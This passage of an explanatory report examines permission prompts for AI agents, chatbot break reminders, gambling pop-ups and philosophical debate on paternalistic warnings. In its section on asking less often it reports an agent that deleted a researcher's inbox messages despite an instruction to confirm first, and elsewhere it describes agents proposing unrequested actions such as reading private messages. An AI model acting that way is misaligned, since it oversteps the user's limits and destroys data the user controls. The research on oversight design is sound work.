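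People felt in control with all three designs. Their ratings of control did not differ reliably, and their ratings of effort, understanding and willingness to use the design with a real assistant were also similar. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore not have learned that standing rules protected people less.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule will produce, so that they understand how much they are leaving undecided. For actions that are easy to reverse, the assistant could instead start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. The experiment did not test either idea.

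### Why they refused more than the coding testers

People who had to approve every action stopped more than four times the share of bad actions that the coding testers stopped. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but other evidence makes some causes more plausible.

Plain language probably helped, because people can understand "Read your private messages" without having to work out what a shell command will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a short conventional description, people stopped 45% of the bad requests and 8% of the legitimate ones. With the fullest version, which quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action, and explained what it would do given the earlier steps, they stopped 76% and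 14%. The gap between the two rates rose from 37 to 62 percentage points, but the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

Only 20 people used each version, so these figures are imprecise. But even people who saw the short description stopped more than three times as large a share as the coding testers did, which suggests that wording explains only part of the difference.

The number of prompts seems to matter less, since Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session. In the simulated day, people with ten prompts blocked no more than people with 18, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt compared with eight.

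The kind of bad action may matter more. People need no technical knowledge to reject a lounge pass they did not ask for, but a programmer often has to predict a command's effects to reject a dangerous one. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that programmers also care whether an action matches what they wanted, and it recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A coding prompt might therefore be easier to judge if it pointed out when a command went beyond the user's request.

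Familiar risks may also have helped, since people understand what it means to lose money or have a stranger read their messages. But participants in both studies had nothing real to lose, so any such effect came from imagining the consequences.

Two features of the simulated day probably inflated the result. First, seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so people saw a questionable one every minute or so and had good reason to stay alert, whereas each coding tester saw one dangerous command among routine ones. Second, earlier questions had prepared people for these actions with examples such as the assistant reading private messages or bank accounts without being asked, buying an optional pass, or announcing the user's plans in public. Six of the seven unrequested actions closely resembled one of these examples. Nearly everyone approved the seventh, a call to the airport, but it was also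 the least worrying.

An assistant in daily use would propose far fewer unrequested actions, and nobody would warn its user about them beforehand, so people would probably stop fewer than 60% of these actions.

### Asking less often

Users do not always object to approving an agent's actions. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by people who use OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They were annoyed when the agent asked about a step they had already approved, or when a prompt appeared where they could not answer it. One user had a standing rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent to work.

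Such a rule protects the user only if software enforces it. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox despite being told to "confirm before acting". To enforce rules, Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools into categories. In tests of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The experiment avoided these errors because Yan had assigned the categories by hand, so the same rules might protect people even less in a real product.

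Another approach is to predict how the user would answer a permission prompt. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people, and it was right 85.1% of the time.

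That is less impressive than it sounds, because people had agreed to share the data in 69% of the test cases, so always predicting "yes" would have been 69% accurate. With no earlier answers from a user, the system was slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, and the user would still have to answer the rest.

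The researchers also trained and tested the system only on answers of "always share" and "never share", but on average more than half of people's answers applied to one occasion only, which fits the popularity of "ask" in the simulated day. A system that learns from people's choices also learns their mistakes. When the assistant asked for data it did not need, and people believed it was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, and a system that predicted their choices perfectly would do the same.

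*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that makes permissions narrower. In many products, clicking "Always Allow" when an agent tries to email a report lets it send any file to anyone from then on. ConLeash instead offers choices such as allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient, and prompts the user again only when the agent goes beyond those limits.

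In a test with 16 people, most of whom used AI agents regularly, participants chose "Always Allow" for 46% of decisions with ConLeash and 13% with ordinary prompts. Their earlier choices let 42% of the agent's actions run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. People could also type their own rules, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules, and failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos".

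People therefore seem more willing to decide in advance when the permission is narrow, which supports the idea that broad categories led Yan's participants to choose "ask". Convenience may also have played a part, since 13 of the 16 said before the test that they sometimes clicked "Always Allow" just to make prompts stop. A hasty click does less damage when it covers one folder. But the user results cover which options people chose and preferred, so it is unclear how often they refused when the agent went too far and ConLeash asked again. In the simulated day, when people's own rules triggered a prompt about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time.

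## Break reminders in chatbots

A break reminder interrupts a long conversation with a chatbot and suggests that the user stop for a while. Unlike a permission prompt, it is meant to make users reconsider their own choice to continue. ChatGPT began showing break reminders in August 2025, and California requires them for minors who use companion chatbots. No published field trial seems to have tested whether they work. The closest evidence comes from online gambling, where about 99% of long slot-machine sessions continued past a similar message.

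### ChatGPT's reminder

ChatGPT shows a break reminder during "long sessions", according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The reminder is a box headed "Just checking in", with the text "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

OpenAI did not say how long a session has to be to trigger a reminder, or whether the topic matters. It said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. The announcement included no test results, and OpenAI does not seem to have published any since.

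The buttons would make such results hard to interpret. Neither button is labeled as a way to end the conversation, and "This was helpful" is a rating of the reminder. Someone who clicks it might stop or carry on, and someone who takes the advice might close the app without clicking anything. OpenAI would have to measure what people did next, including whether they came back ten minutes later.

A break reminder can also be a false alarm, since someone who has spent two hours revising for an exam may have good reason to continue. OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, because the person has finished what they came to do, but a long session is not necessarily a bad one.

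### Who must be reminded, and of what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant like ChatGPT could well meet the definition, since people can also use it for company.

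Under California law, if the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show them a clear notice at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The notice must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law doesn't require regular reminders for adults, and the operator has to tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required reminders for every user, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

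New York's rule, which took effect in November 2025, covers every user. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. Operators don't have to suggest a break. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

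Neither law requires the chatbot to wait for an answer, so the legal minimum is a notice, not a confirmation prompt. A line of text that the user scrolls past could be enough. SB 243 also doesn't define when an interaction counts as "continuing", so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes five times a day might never see the three-hour reminder, despite spending more than three hours with it in total.

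Other states have since passed similar laws. The table, based on MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), shows how often these laws require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human.

| States | Adults | Minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |
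| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

Oregon's law requires the reminder for minors to suggest a break, but Washington's does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Lawmakers have begun to go beyond reminders. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which imposes time limits on minors' use of chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An August version of *SB 1119* rewrote the part of SB 243 that contains the three-hour reminder and appears to have left the reminder out, so the new limits may replace it.

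New York followed on 28 October with a law that bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a federal bill that has passed a House committee would require breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use.

### What researchers have measured

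The nearest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *CompanionSim* (2026), in which Americans rated chatbots that behaved in different ways. When a chatbot stated that it was an AI, people liked it less and had less confidence in its competence (cognitive trust). The paper does not list lower emotional (affective) trust or lower humanlikeness among the significant effects. If affective trust did not fall, the statement made the chatbot less appealing without weakening the feeling closest to attachment. But participants only rated the chatbots' behaviour, so the results don't show whether a notice would lead anyone to stop talking.

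Research on wellbeing has studied chatbot use, not reminders. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers attribute to less contact with other people. But people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to chatbots, so the study can't establish that using chatbots less would help. Even if the researchers' explanation is correct, a break would help mainly if people spent it with someone else.

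From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to send the state an annual report. The law limits the report to crisis referrals and related procedures, so it won't cover what minors do after a break reminder.

### Whether "not human" reminders could backfire

The argument for telling people that a chatbot is not human applies even to those who already know it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a person anyway. A reminder is meant to interrupt that process before they become attached.

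Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, doubt this. In a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises, they make three points:

- Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know perfectly well that the chatbot isn't human, and become strongly attached all the same.
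- People may confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment.
- Some people take comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't a person. Reminding them of this could make a lonely person feel lonelier.

The first point is the best supported, and it is a serious problem for any reminder meant to work by informing people. It is less of a problem for Bores, who argues that people lose sight of something they know. Reminders can sometimes help then, as the message about false news did in the experiment on sharing political tweets. But someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year has probably not lost sight of what it is.

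There is some evidence against the second point. In an experiment described in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), people revealed more to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was a person. This suggests that knowing the truth makes people more guarded. However, the experiment compared people who knew they were talking to a chatbot with people who had been misled. Users of companion chatbots already know, so the experiment doesn't show how repeated reminders affect them.

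The third point is plausible but untested. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk depends on the conversation, and that a reminder may do less harm when the subject is less emotional. A fixed three-hour timer triggers a reminder whatever the subject. They want researchers to study when reminders should appear and when they should be held back, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want research on the wording.

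None of these objections applies to a message that only suggests a break. ChatGPT's reminder mentions only a break, New York's notice mentions only that the chatbot isn't human, and California's must mention both. A trial that randomly assigned people to one of these three messages, or to none, could show which part helps and which hurts. It would need to run for months, since people are likely to get used to any repeated message.

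### A pop-up after 1,000 slot games

In 2011 the Austrian gambling site win2day began interrupting people who had played 1,000 online slot games in a row. Each game takes three or four seconds, so this was roughly an hour of play. A box covering about an eighth of the screen read, "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" Choosing "yes" dismissed the box, and "no" closed the game.

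*Is “pop-up” messaging in online slot machine gambling effective* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. About 1% of sessions in each sample reached 1,000 games. In 2013 the site replaced the message with a more informative one, which said that only a few people play more than 1,000 games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise as a session goes on, and that a break often helps. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared the two versions using 800,000 sessions for each.

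| Study and message | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Ended at the 1,000th game | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 study, no message | 4,220 | 5 | 0.12% |
| 2014 study, plain message | 4,205 | 45 | 1.07% |
| 2015 study, plain message | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
| 2015 study, informative message | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

(The second paper gives the last figure as 1.39%, but its counts give 1.42%.)

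The first study's figure of nine times more gamblers stopping is accurate but makes the effect sound larger than it was. The plain message led to about one additional stop per 105 long sessions. The informative version roughly doubled the plain message's stopping rate, adding one more stop per 130 or so long sessions.

The message almost certainly caused the stops, because the number of sessions ending at exactly 1,000 games jumped while the numbers just before and after did not. It is less clear that the new information caused the improvement in 2013. The researchers did not assign players to the messages at random, and the informative message was also longer and newer than the plain one, which players had been seeing for about two years. The rate of stops after the plain message was more than a third lower in the second study than in the first, as one would expect if players had got used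 to it, although the players or games may also have changed. Novelty could therefore explain some of the informative message's advantage.

Most players who ended a session at a message played on past it in another session. This was true of 59 of the 71 people who stopped at the plain message and 98 of the 139 who stopped at the informative one. The messages may have worked mostly on people who were nearly ready to stop. The researchers did not report whether those who stopped gambled less over the following week.

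### A randomised test in Denmark

Two Danish experiments measured how much people gambled over several weeks. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do behaviorally informed pop-up messages curb problematic gambling behavior?* (2023), two gambling companies randomly assigned players to different messages or none. One message, the "reality check", appeared after each hour of continuous play. It showed how long players had been logged in, how much they had bet and how much they had won or lost, with a prompt to log out or continue.

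The reality check made no significant difference to the amount people bet. Casino players who saw it bet 4.5% more than those who saw no message, and sports bettors 2.1% more, but chance could easily explain both figures. Among the quarter of casino players who had been betting most, those who saw it bet 9.7% less. That could also be chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a small rise, but the experiment does not rule out a useful effect on this group.

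A different message warned some casino players that they played more than average, and those players bet 8.9% more. The increase was statistically significant, but it was one of six such comparisons in the experiments, and one result like this could well occur by chance.

These results are compatible with the Austrian ones. If only one session in a hundred is long, and a pop-up ends one in a hundred of those, total betting will hardly change, and an experiment of this size could not detect the difference. The Danish players had also been seeing reality checks before the experiment began, so many may already have stopped noticing them. The authority made the messages easy to dismiss because it wanted to test the effect of the information, not of added friction. A pop-up that was harder to dismiss might have had a larger effect.

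### How conversation differs from gambling

Break reminders could work better in chatbots than pop-ups do on slot machines. Chatbot users are already reading, so they may be more likely to take in a written message, and they are not trying to win back money they have just lost.

A break reminder in a chatbot gives people less useful information than one on a slot machine. Slot machine players may not know how much they have lost, and many wrongly believe that a win becomes more likely the longer they play. "You've been chatting a while" doesn't correct any similar mistake. Conversations also lack the natural stopping point that a slot machine offers every few seconds, so a reminder may interrupt an explanation or a difficult story.

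Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can also undermine the message. For example, it might follow a notice that it isn't human with a reply that implies it is. The Washington Legislature's bill requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing anything that conflicts with the notice. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help when a chatbot asks an interesting question just after the user has decided to leave.

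Break reminders in slot games and chatbots differ most in what counts as success. Slot players lose money on average with every game, so nearly every session that ends early saves the player money. With a chatbot, the same 1% could be teenagers who went to bed or students who abandoned their homework. Researchers would need to know what people were doing when the reminder appeared and whether they were later glad to have stopped.

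One way around this is to let users set their own time limit in advance. Auer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which gamblers set a spending limit and were more likely to keep to it if a pop-up notified them when they had reached it. A chatbot could similarly ask users how long they want to spend and remind them when the time is up. Users might have lost track of the time, and the reminder would be based on their own limit instead of the company's.

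## Whether an override with friction respects the person

A user who sets their own time limit has little reason to resent the reminder, because it follows from a decision they made. But most warnings and confirmation prompts reflect someone else's view of what the user should do, which raises the question of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will benefit them.

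It is debatable whether a warning that people can override meets the first condition. According to the encyclopedia, a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with anyone's liberty. But a smoker can light a cigarette without looking at the label, whereas a confirmation prompt stops people until they respond.

### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill discusses a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, Mill argues, anyone may seize them and turn them back. This does not really infringe their liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, nobody else can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn them and let them cross. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people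 who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Later philosophers developed this into *soft paternalism*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the person speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist must let them. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop them anyway.

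The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's principle that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, or if a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. This principle would justify checking that someone's choice is informed and voluntary, but not making the choice tedious in the hope that they give up.

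A warning with an override resembles this principle because it stops people, tells them the danger and lets them continue. But someone standing at the bridge can hear the walker's answer, while a browser receives only a click, which shows that a person wants to continue but not that they know the risk. Most people heeded Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, yet readers of its text did no better than guessing when asked where the threat came from.

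Soft paternalists could demand better proof of understanding, such as a quiz. Mill seems to have required less. He thought the law could make sellers label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a substance is poisonous, but he did not propose testing whether buyers had read the label. On this view, a warning is adequate if it gives people a fair chance to learn about the danger.

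### The tenth identical warning

Feinberg's principle supports the first warning about a website much more strongly than the tenth. The first may tell the user something new. Once they have read it and continued, stopping them again is no longer necessary to find out what they want.

Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), gives another reason to object to repetition. If a spouse who normally respects your judgement once forces you to do something for your own good, you might not mind. Constant interference can be more insulting, even without force, because it implies that you can't choose well in general.

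Some warnings are still worth repeating, because the user may have dismissed the last one without reading it, or the danger may have changed since. When Chrome discarded people's overrides and warned them again, a minority turned back, some probably because they regretted a hasty decision. But a tenth warning is less necessary than the first, and it is less likely to inform anyone because people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.

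This objection applies when a warning repeats a question the user has already answered. In the three-week phone experiment, many students always saw the same style of warning, but each warning listed the permissions for a different app, so the students had a new decision to make each time.

### How a warning can insult people

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because it is disrespectful, and only secondarily because it restricts freedom. If they are right, an override button does not answer the objection. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes an influential definition by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. In her account, A treats B paternalistically if A's behaviour:

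- aims to affect B, or something B is entitled to control
- substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's
- concerns B's own interests, or other matters that are legitimately B's to control
- rests on A's belief that A's judgement or agency is better than B's in those matters

Fox illustrates the idea with Angus, who is trying to give up smoking. Every morning, his brother Malcolm buys all the packets of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, and may even help him do what he wants, but he still treats Angus like a child.

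A warning with an override may meet Shiffrin's second condition even though the user makes the final decision, because substitution can be partial. *Identity Threat* describes Tina, who thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study, and who takes some control over that choice from Ursula. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education and still deny that this entitles Tina to guide her choice. Browser makers know far more about certificates than most users do, but a user could make the same objection.

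The philosopher George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. In his main example, Peter's daughter Claire has a month to choose between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. Peter doubts that she will weigh the evidence properly, so that same evening he gives her income statistics, job prospects and other information meant to steer her towards law. Galley's *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026) lists Tsai's three conditions: the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence, conveys that distrust, and intrudes before the person has had a chance to work through the reasons independently.

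Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it arguably met all three conditions. Twitter doubted that people would read the article without a reminder, made this doubt obvious, and interrupted them as they were about to share. The advice was good, but that doesn't justify the prompt, since Peter's statistics may have been accurate too.

Users also can't reply to a software warning. Galley thinks persuasion can be disrespectful when the persuader expects people to think about the reasons but gives them no chance to argue back. Someone who sees a certificate warning for a printer they set up themselves may know exactly why it appeared. They can't explain this to the browser, and have to click through the same steps as someone who doesn't know.

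### Replies to the charge of insult

Galley replies that Tsai's example depends on features that are not part of persuasion itself, such as Peter speaking that same evening and refusing to be persuaded himself. Without them, Galley argues, Peter's distrust would be unproblematic. Galley adds that persuasion always involves some distrust, because there is no point in giving reasons to someone who you think has already reasoned correctly. It also involves trust that they can respond to those reasons. Refusing to reason with people can be more insulting than trying to persuade them. In Galley's example, David, an expert on vaccine misinformation, meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child, and he says nothing because he assumes that she can't follow the evidence. A browser that silently blocked a risky site would treat its users in much the same way.

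A browser warning also doesn't have to imply that users reason badly. Claire could have looked up lawyers' salaries herself, but users can't see that a certificate has failed a check until the browser shows a warning. The warning also appears just before their data is exposed, which is the last time the information can help. This is a strong defence of browser warnings but a weaker one of Twitter's prompt, since Twitter users already knew whether they had read the article.

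Fox agrees that paternalism is insulting but denies that the insult is special, since a burglar also fails to treat the victim as an equal. Fox argues that paternalists who act out of care for someone at least acknowledge that the person matters, which makes the insult milder. This argument applies well to a worried friend, but it applies to a company only to the extent that the warning exists for the user's sake and not to protect the company's reputation.

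A warning may also be more respectful if everyone sees the same one. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that the state has an advantage over individuals here, because general laws are less likely to stigmatise anyone. Similarly, a certificate warning appears to everyone who opens the affected site, so it implies nothing about any particular visitor. A message telling a gambler that they play more than average is much more personal, but also more likely to be relevant.

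Consent answers the question more directly. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that treating people in a way they have rationally agreed to is not paternalistic, because their own judgement has authorised it. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* similarly argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against a person's will. If so, it matters that Chrome users can turn off the warnings about unencrypted sites. But people tend to keep default settings, so leaving the warnings on is weak evidence that they agree to them.

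### Informing, steering and slowing down

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish between persuading people with reasons and shaping their choices by other means. In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes their view that deliberately shaping a person's choice imposes one's will on that person, even if they would have reasoned just as badly otherwise. Hausman and Welch accept that persuasion is rarely pure, since a speaker may succeed through a soft smile or an air of authority, but they still see a large difference in aim and attitude between persuading and shaping.

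Cornell thinks they go too far in claiming that giving people information treats them as fully competent, and suggests testing the claim by politely telling everyone in the queue at McDonald's about the nutritional content of their food.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) is more accepting of designs that influence people without reasoning with them. He counts warnings as *nudges*, which steer people but let them go their own way and impose no significant material costs. Some nudges work by informing people, some by making certain choices easier, and some through inertia. A warning that informs is educative because it gives people knowledge they can use to pursue their own aims.

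Both approaches favour a warning that informs, such as the experimental dialog that made people type a software publisher's name. It slowed everyone down by drawing their attention to a fact they needed, but it mainly put people off the fake publisher.

The bright blue button for leaving a site in Chrome's warnings is harder to classify. Its designers wanted it to guide even people who don't read the warning, so by Hausman and Welch's standard it shapes choices instead of giving reasons. Sunstein's definition allows it as long as overriding the warning remains easy. The best argument for the button is that it accurately shows what Google's security experts recommend.

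That argument works less well for the other half of the design, which hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes nudges that people can see from those whose purpose is also obvious. Anyone can see why a browser would highlight the safe option, but a user who doesn't find the hidden link may not realise they have a choice. The encyclopedia also suggests that a nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence after learning about it. Many Chrome users would probably accept the blue button's influence and be less happy about the hidden link, but Google did not ask them in its experiments.

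The encyclopedia also describes an office where people paid for their coffee more often after a painting of eyes was hung above the coffee machine, although most of them had not noticed the painting or connected it with paying. Google's pictures of a staring policeman and a staring criminal relied on the same effect. The pictures barely worked, and they would have been hard to defend as information.

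Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that paternalistic nudges rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the mistakes they are meant to correct. This is a practical as well as a moral problem. Someone who picks the blue button only because it is brighter learns nothing about network attacks and might just as easily click a bright button on a malicious site.

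A prompt that only makes the user wait is the hardest to defend. Mill thought that taxing alcohol purely to discourage drinking differed only in degree from banning it, because the tax would be a ban for people who couldn't afford it and would penalise other drinkers for their tastes. He also opposed limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because it inconvenienced everyone on account of the few who drank too much. A ten-second delay is a far smaller burden, and one such delay would hardly count as a significant cost on Sunstein's definition, though a hundred a day might.

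The best argument for a pure delay is Mill's exception for people too excited or absorbed to think. Someone typing an angry reply, or someone who has been playing a slot machine for an hour, may need time to think more than information. But the delay has to help them think, and the longer wait before a game's permission requests did not seem to do that. If a delay stops good and bad choices equally often, it is hard to defend as a way of helping people choose.

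Cholbi argues that, other things being equal, interfering with which goals people adopt is worse than interfering with how they pursue them. Someone shopping online already wants to keep their card number secret, so a warning about an unencrypted site helps them do what they want. A chatbot's break reminder prompts users to consider whether the conversation is a good use of their time. It may therefore intrude more on their judgement, even though it is easier to dismiss.

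Hard paternalists would object to much of this caution. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, argues that Feinberg made the best available case against their view and that this case fails. If Arneson is right, a steering design might be justified simply because it does more good than harm. For Chrome's certificate warning, this would depend on how the harm from the attacks it prevented compares with what people lost by giving up harmless visits.

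### When the prompt checks an AI agent

Shiffrin's definition gives a different result for permission prompts in AI agents. If a user asks for a tidier inbox and the agent proposes deleting ten years of email, asking first leaves the decision to the user. Deleting the email without asking would come much closer to substituting the developer's judgement for the user's. The prompt protects the user's authority over their own email, so removing the prompt could be more paternalistic than keeping it.

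That authority is worth little if the user can't tell what they are approving. A programmer who sees only "python3 setup.py" can refuse but lacks the information to decide well. Yan's simulated day showed that people's sense of control isn't a reliable guide either.

Too many prompts can also be disrespectful. A user who has chosen to delegate a job to an agent may reasonably object to supervising every step. Cholbi's point about consent suggests letting users decide how often the agent prompts them, as long as they understand what will happen when it doesn't.

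A safeguard meant to control an agent can also add friction to the user's own decisions. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, makes the user name the branch before the agent can overwrite a project's shared history. This checks that the user authorised the overwrite when it was the agent's idea. But if the user had already decided on it, the requirement needs the same justification as any other warning about a person's own choice.

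### When other people are at risk

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so the charge of paternalism is weaker when a prompt protects someone else, as Twitter's partly did. Mill allowed society to interfere with conduct that harms others, but insisted that a risk to others does not always justify interference.

Mill proposed that anyone selling poison record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would hardly hinder an honest buyer, but it would make it much harder to misuse the poison without being caught. He preferred this safeguard to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poisons more expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get. Twitter's extra step before every retweet was more like the certificate, since it reduced sharing from reliable news outlets at least as much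 as sharing from unreliable ones.

People may still feel insulted by a measure that protects others. Cornell imagines a park ranger who protects rare lichens by putting up a sign that forbids people to climb some rocks. Climbers could reasonably assume that the ranger doubts their ability to climb safely, and Cornell thinks this makes the sign paternalistic whatever the ranger intended. Fox replies that this makes the concept of paternalism far too broad, because it would include any action that a stranger could reasonably misread.

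The ranger could avoid the problem by mentioning the lichens. Similarly, browser warnings that stop everyone partly to make site owners fix their certificates could state that purpose. They mention only the visitor's own safety, so people who turn back from a harmless site lose something for other people's benefit without being told. Stopping them for that reason is not paternalism, but the warning is not fully open with them about why they were stopped.

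### Who is to blame after an unread click

A designer can argue that a warning respects people even if they dismiss it without reading it. Adults routinely skip instructions and small print, and Herley's argument about the effort that security advice demands suggests that this is often sensible. Forcing them to read the warning would be more intrusive. Cornell notes that having a choice can matter as a sign of respect, whether or not it leads to better results. People who want to make their own decisions also have to accept some responsibility for the bad ones.

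A less charitable interpretation is that the click mainly protects the designer. Mill defended the poison register using Jeremy Bentham's phrase "preappointed evidence", meaning formalities such as signatures and witnesses that help settle later disputes. A confirmation click can serve the same purpose. But a formality is good evidence of informed agreement only if the people who complete it usually understand what they are agreeing to. Nearly half the Chrome users who overrode a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Such clicks are evidence that the warning was displayed, but only weak evidence that the user understood it.

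In American injury law, a formality such as signing a waiver can greatly limit a person's right to compensation. The doctrine of *assumption of risk*, which Feldman and Stein trace to the mid-nineteenth century in *Assuming the Risk*, holds that individuals are responsible for risks they choose to take. *Contract's Revenge* argues that signed waivers have since displaced large parts of the law on compensation for injuries. It cites a lawyers' manual claiming that a well-written waiver can protect a business from liability for its own negligence in at least 45 states, and considers this claim only somewhat exaggerated.

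However, every state refuses to enforce some waivers on grounds of public policy, according to *Unenforceable Waivers* (2023), which gives the example of a skier who hit a pole at a Vermont resort. A company could use a click on "Allow" as it would a signed waiver, to argue about who was at fault, although the two are not the same.

Users may make that argument against themselves. *Justifying Bad Deals* proposes that people take comfort in believing that contracts are fair and that agreeing to them means something, which would help explain why both consumers and courts keep referring to what consumers "agreed" to. Similarly, someone whose agent deletes a folder after they clicked "Allow" might blame their own carelessness and never ask why the prompt was so easy to misread.

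Feinberg's principle makes this transfer of blame hard to justify. It permits stopping people to check that their choice is informed and voluntary. A designer who knows that most people click without reading can't take a click as proof of an informed choice. The designer did leave the decision to users, but that doesn't make users solely responsible for the result. A company that has evidence that its prompts go unread but still relies on them as the only safeguard is mostly protecting itself. Anthropic had such evidence about Claude Code and added an automated check, which moved some of the work of preventing harm back to the company.
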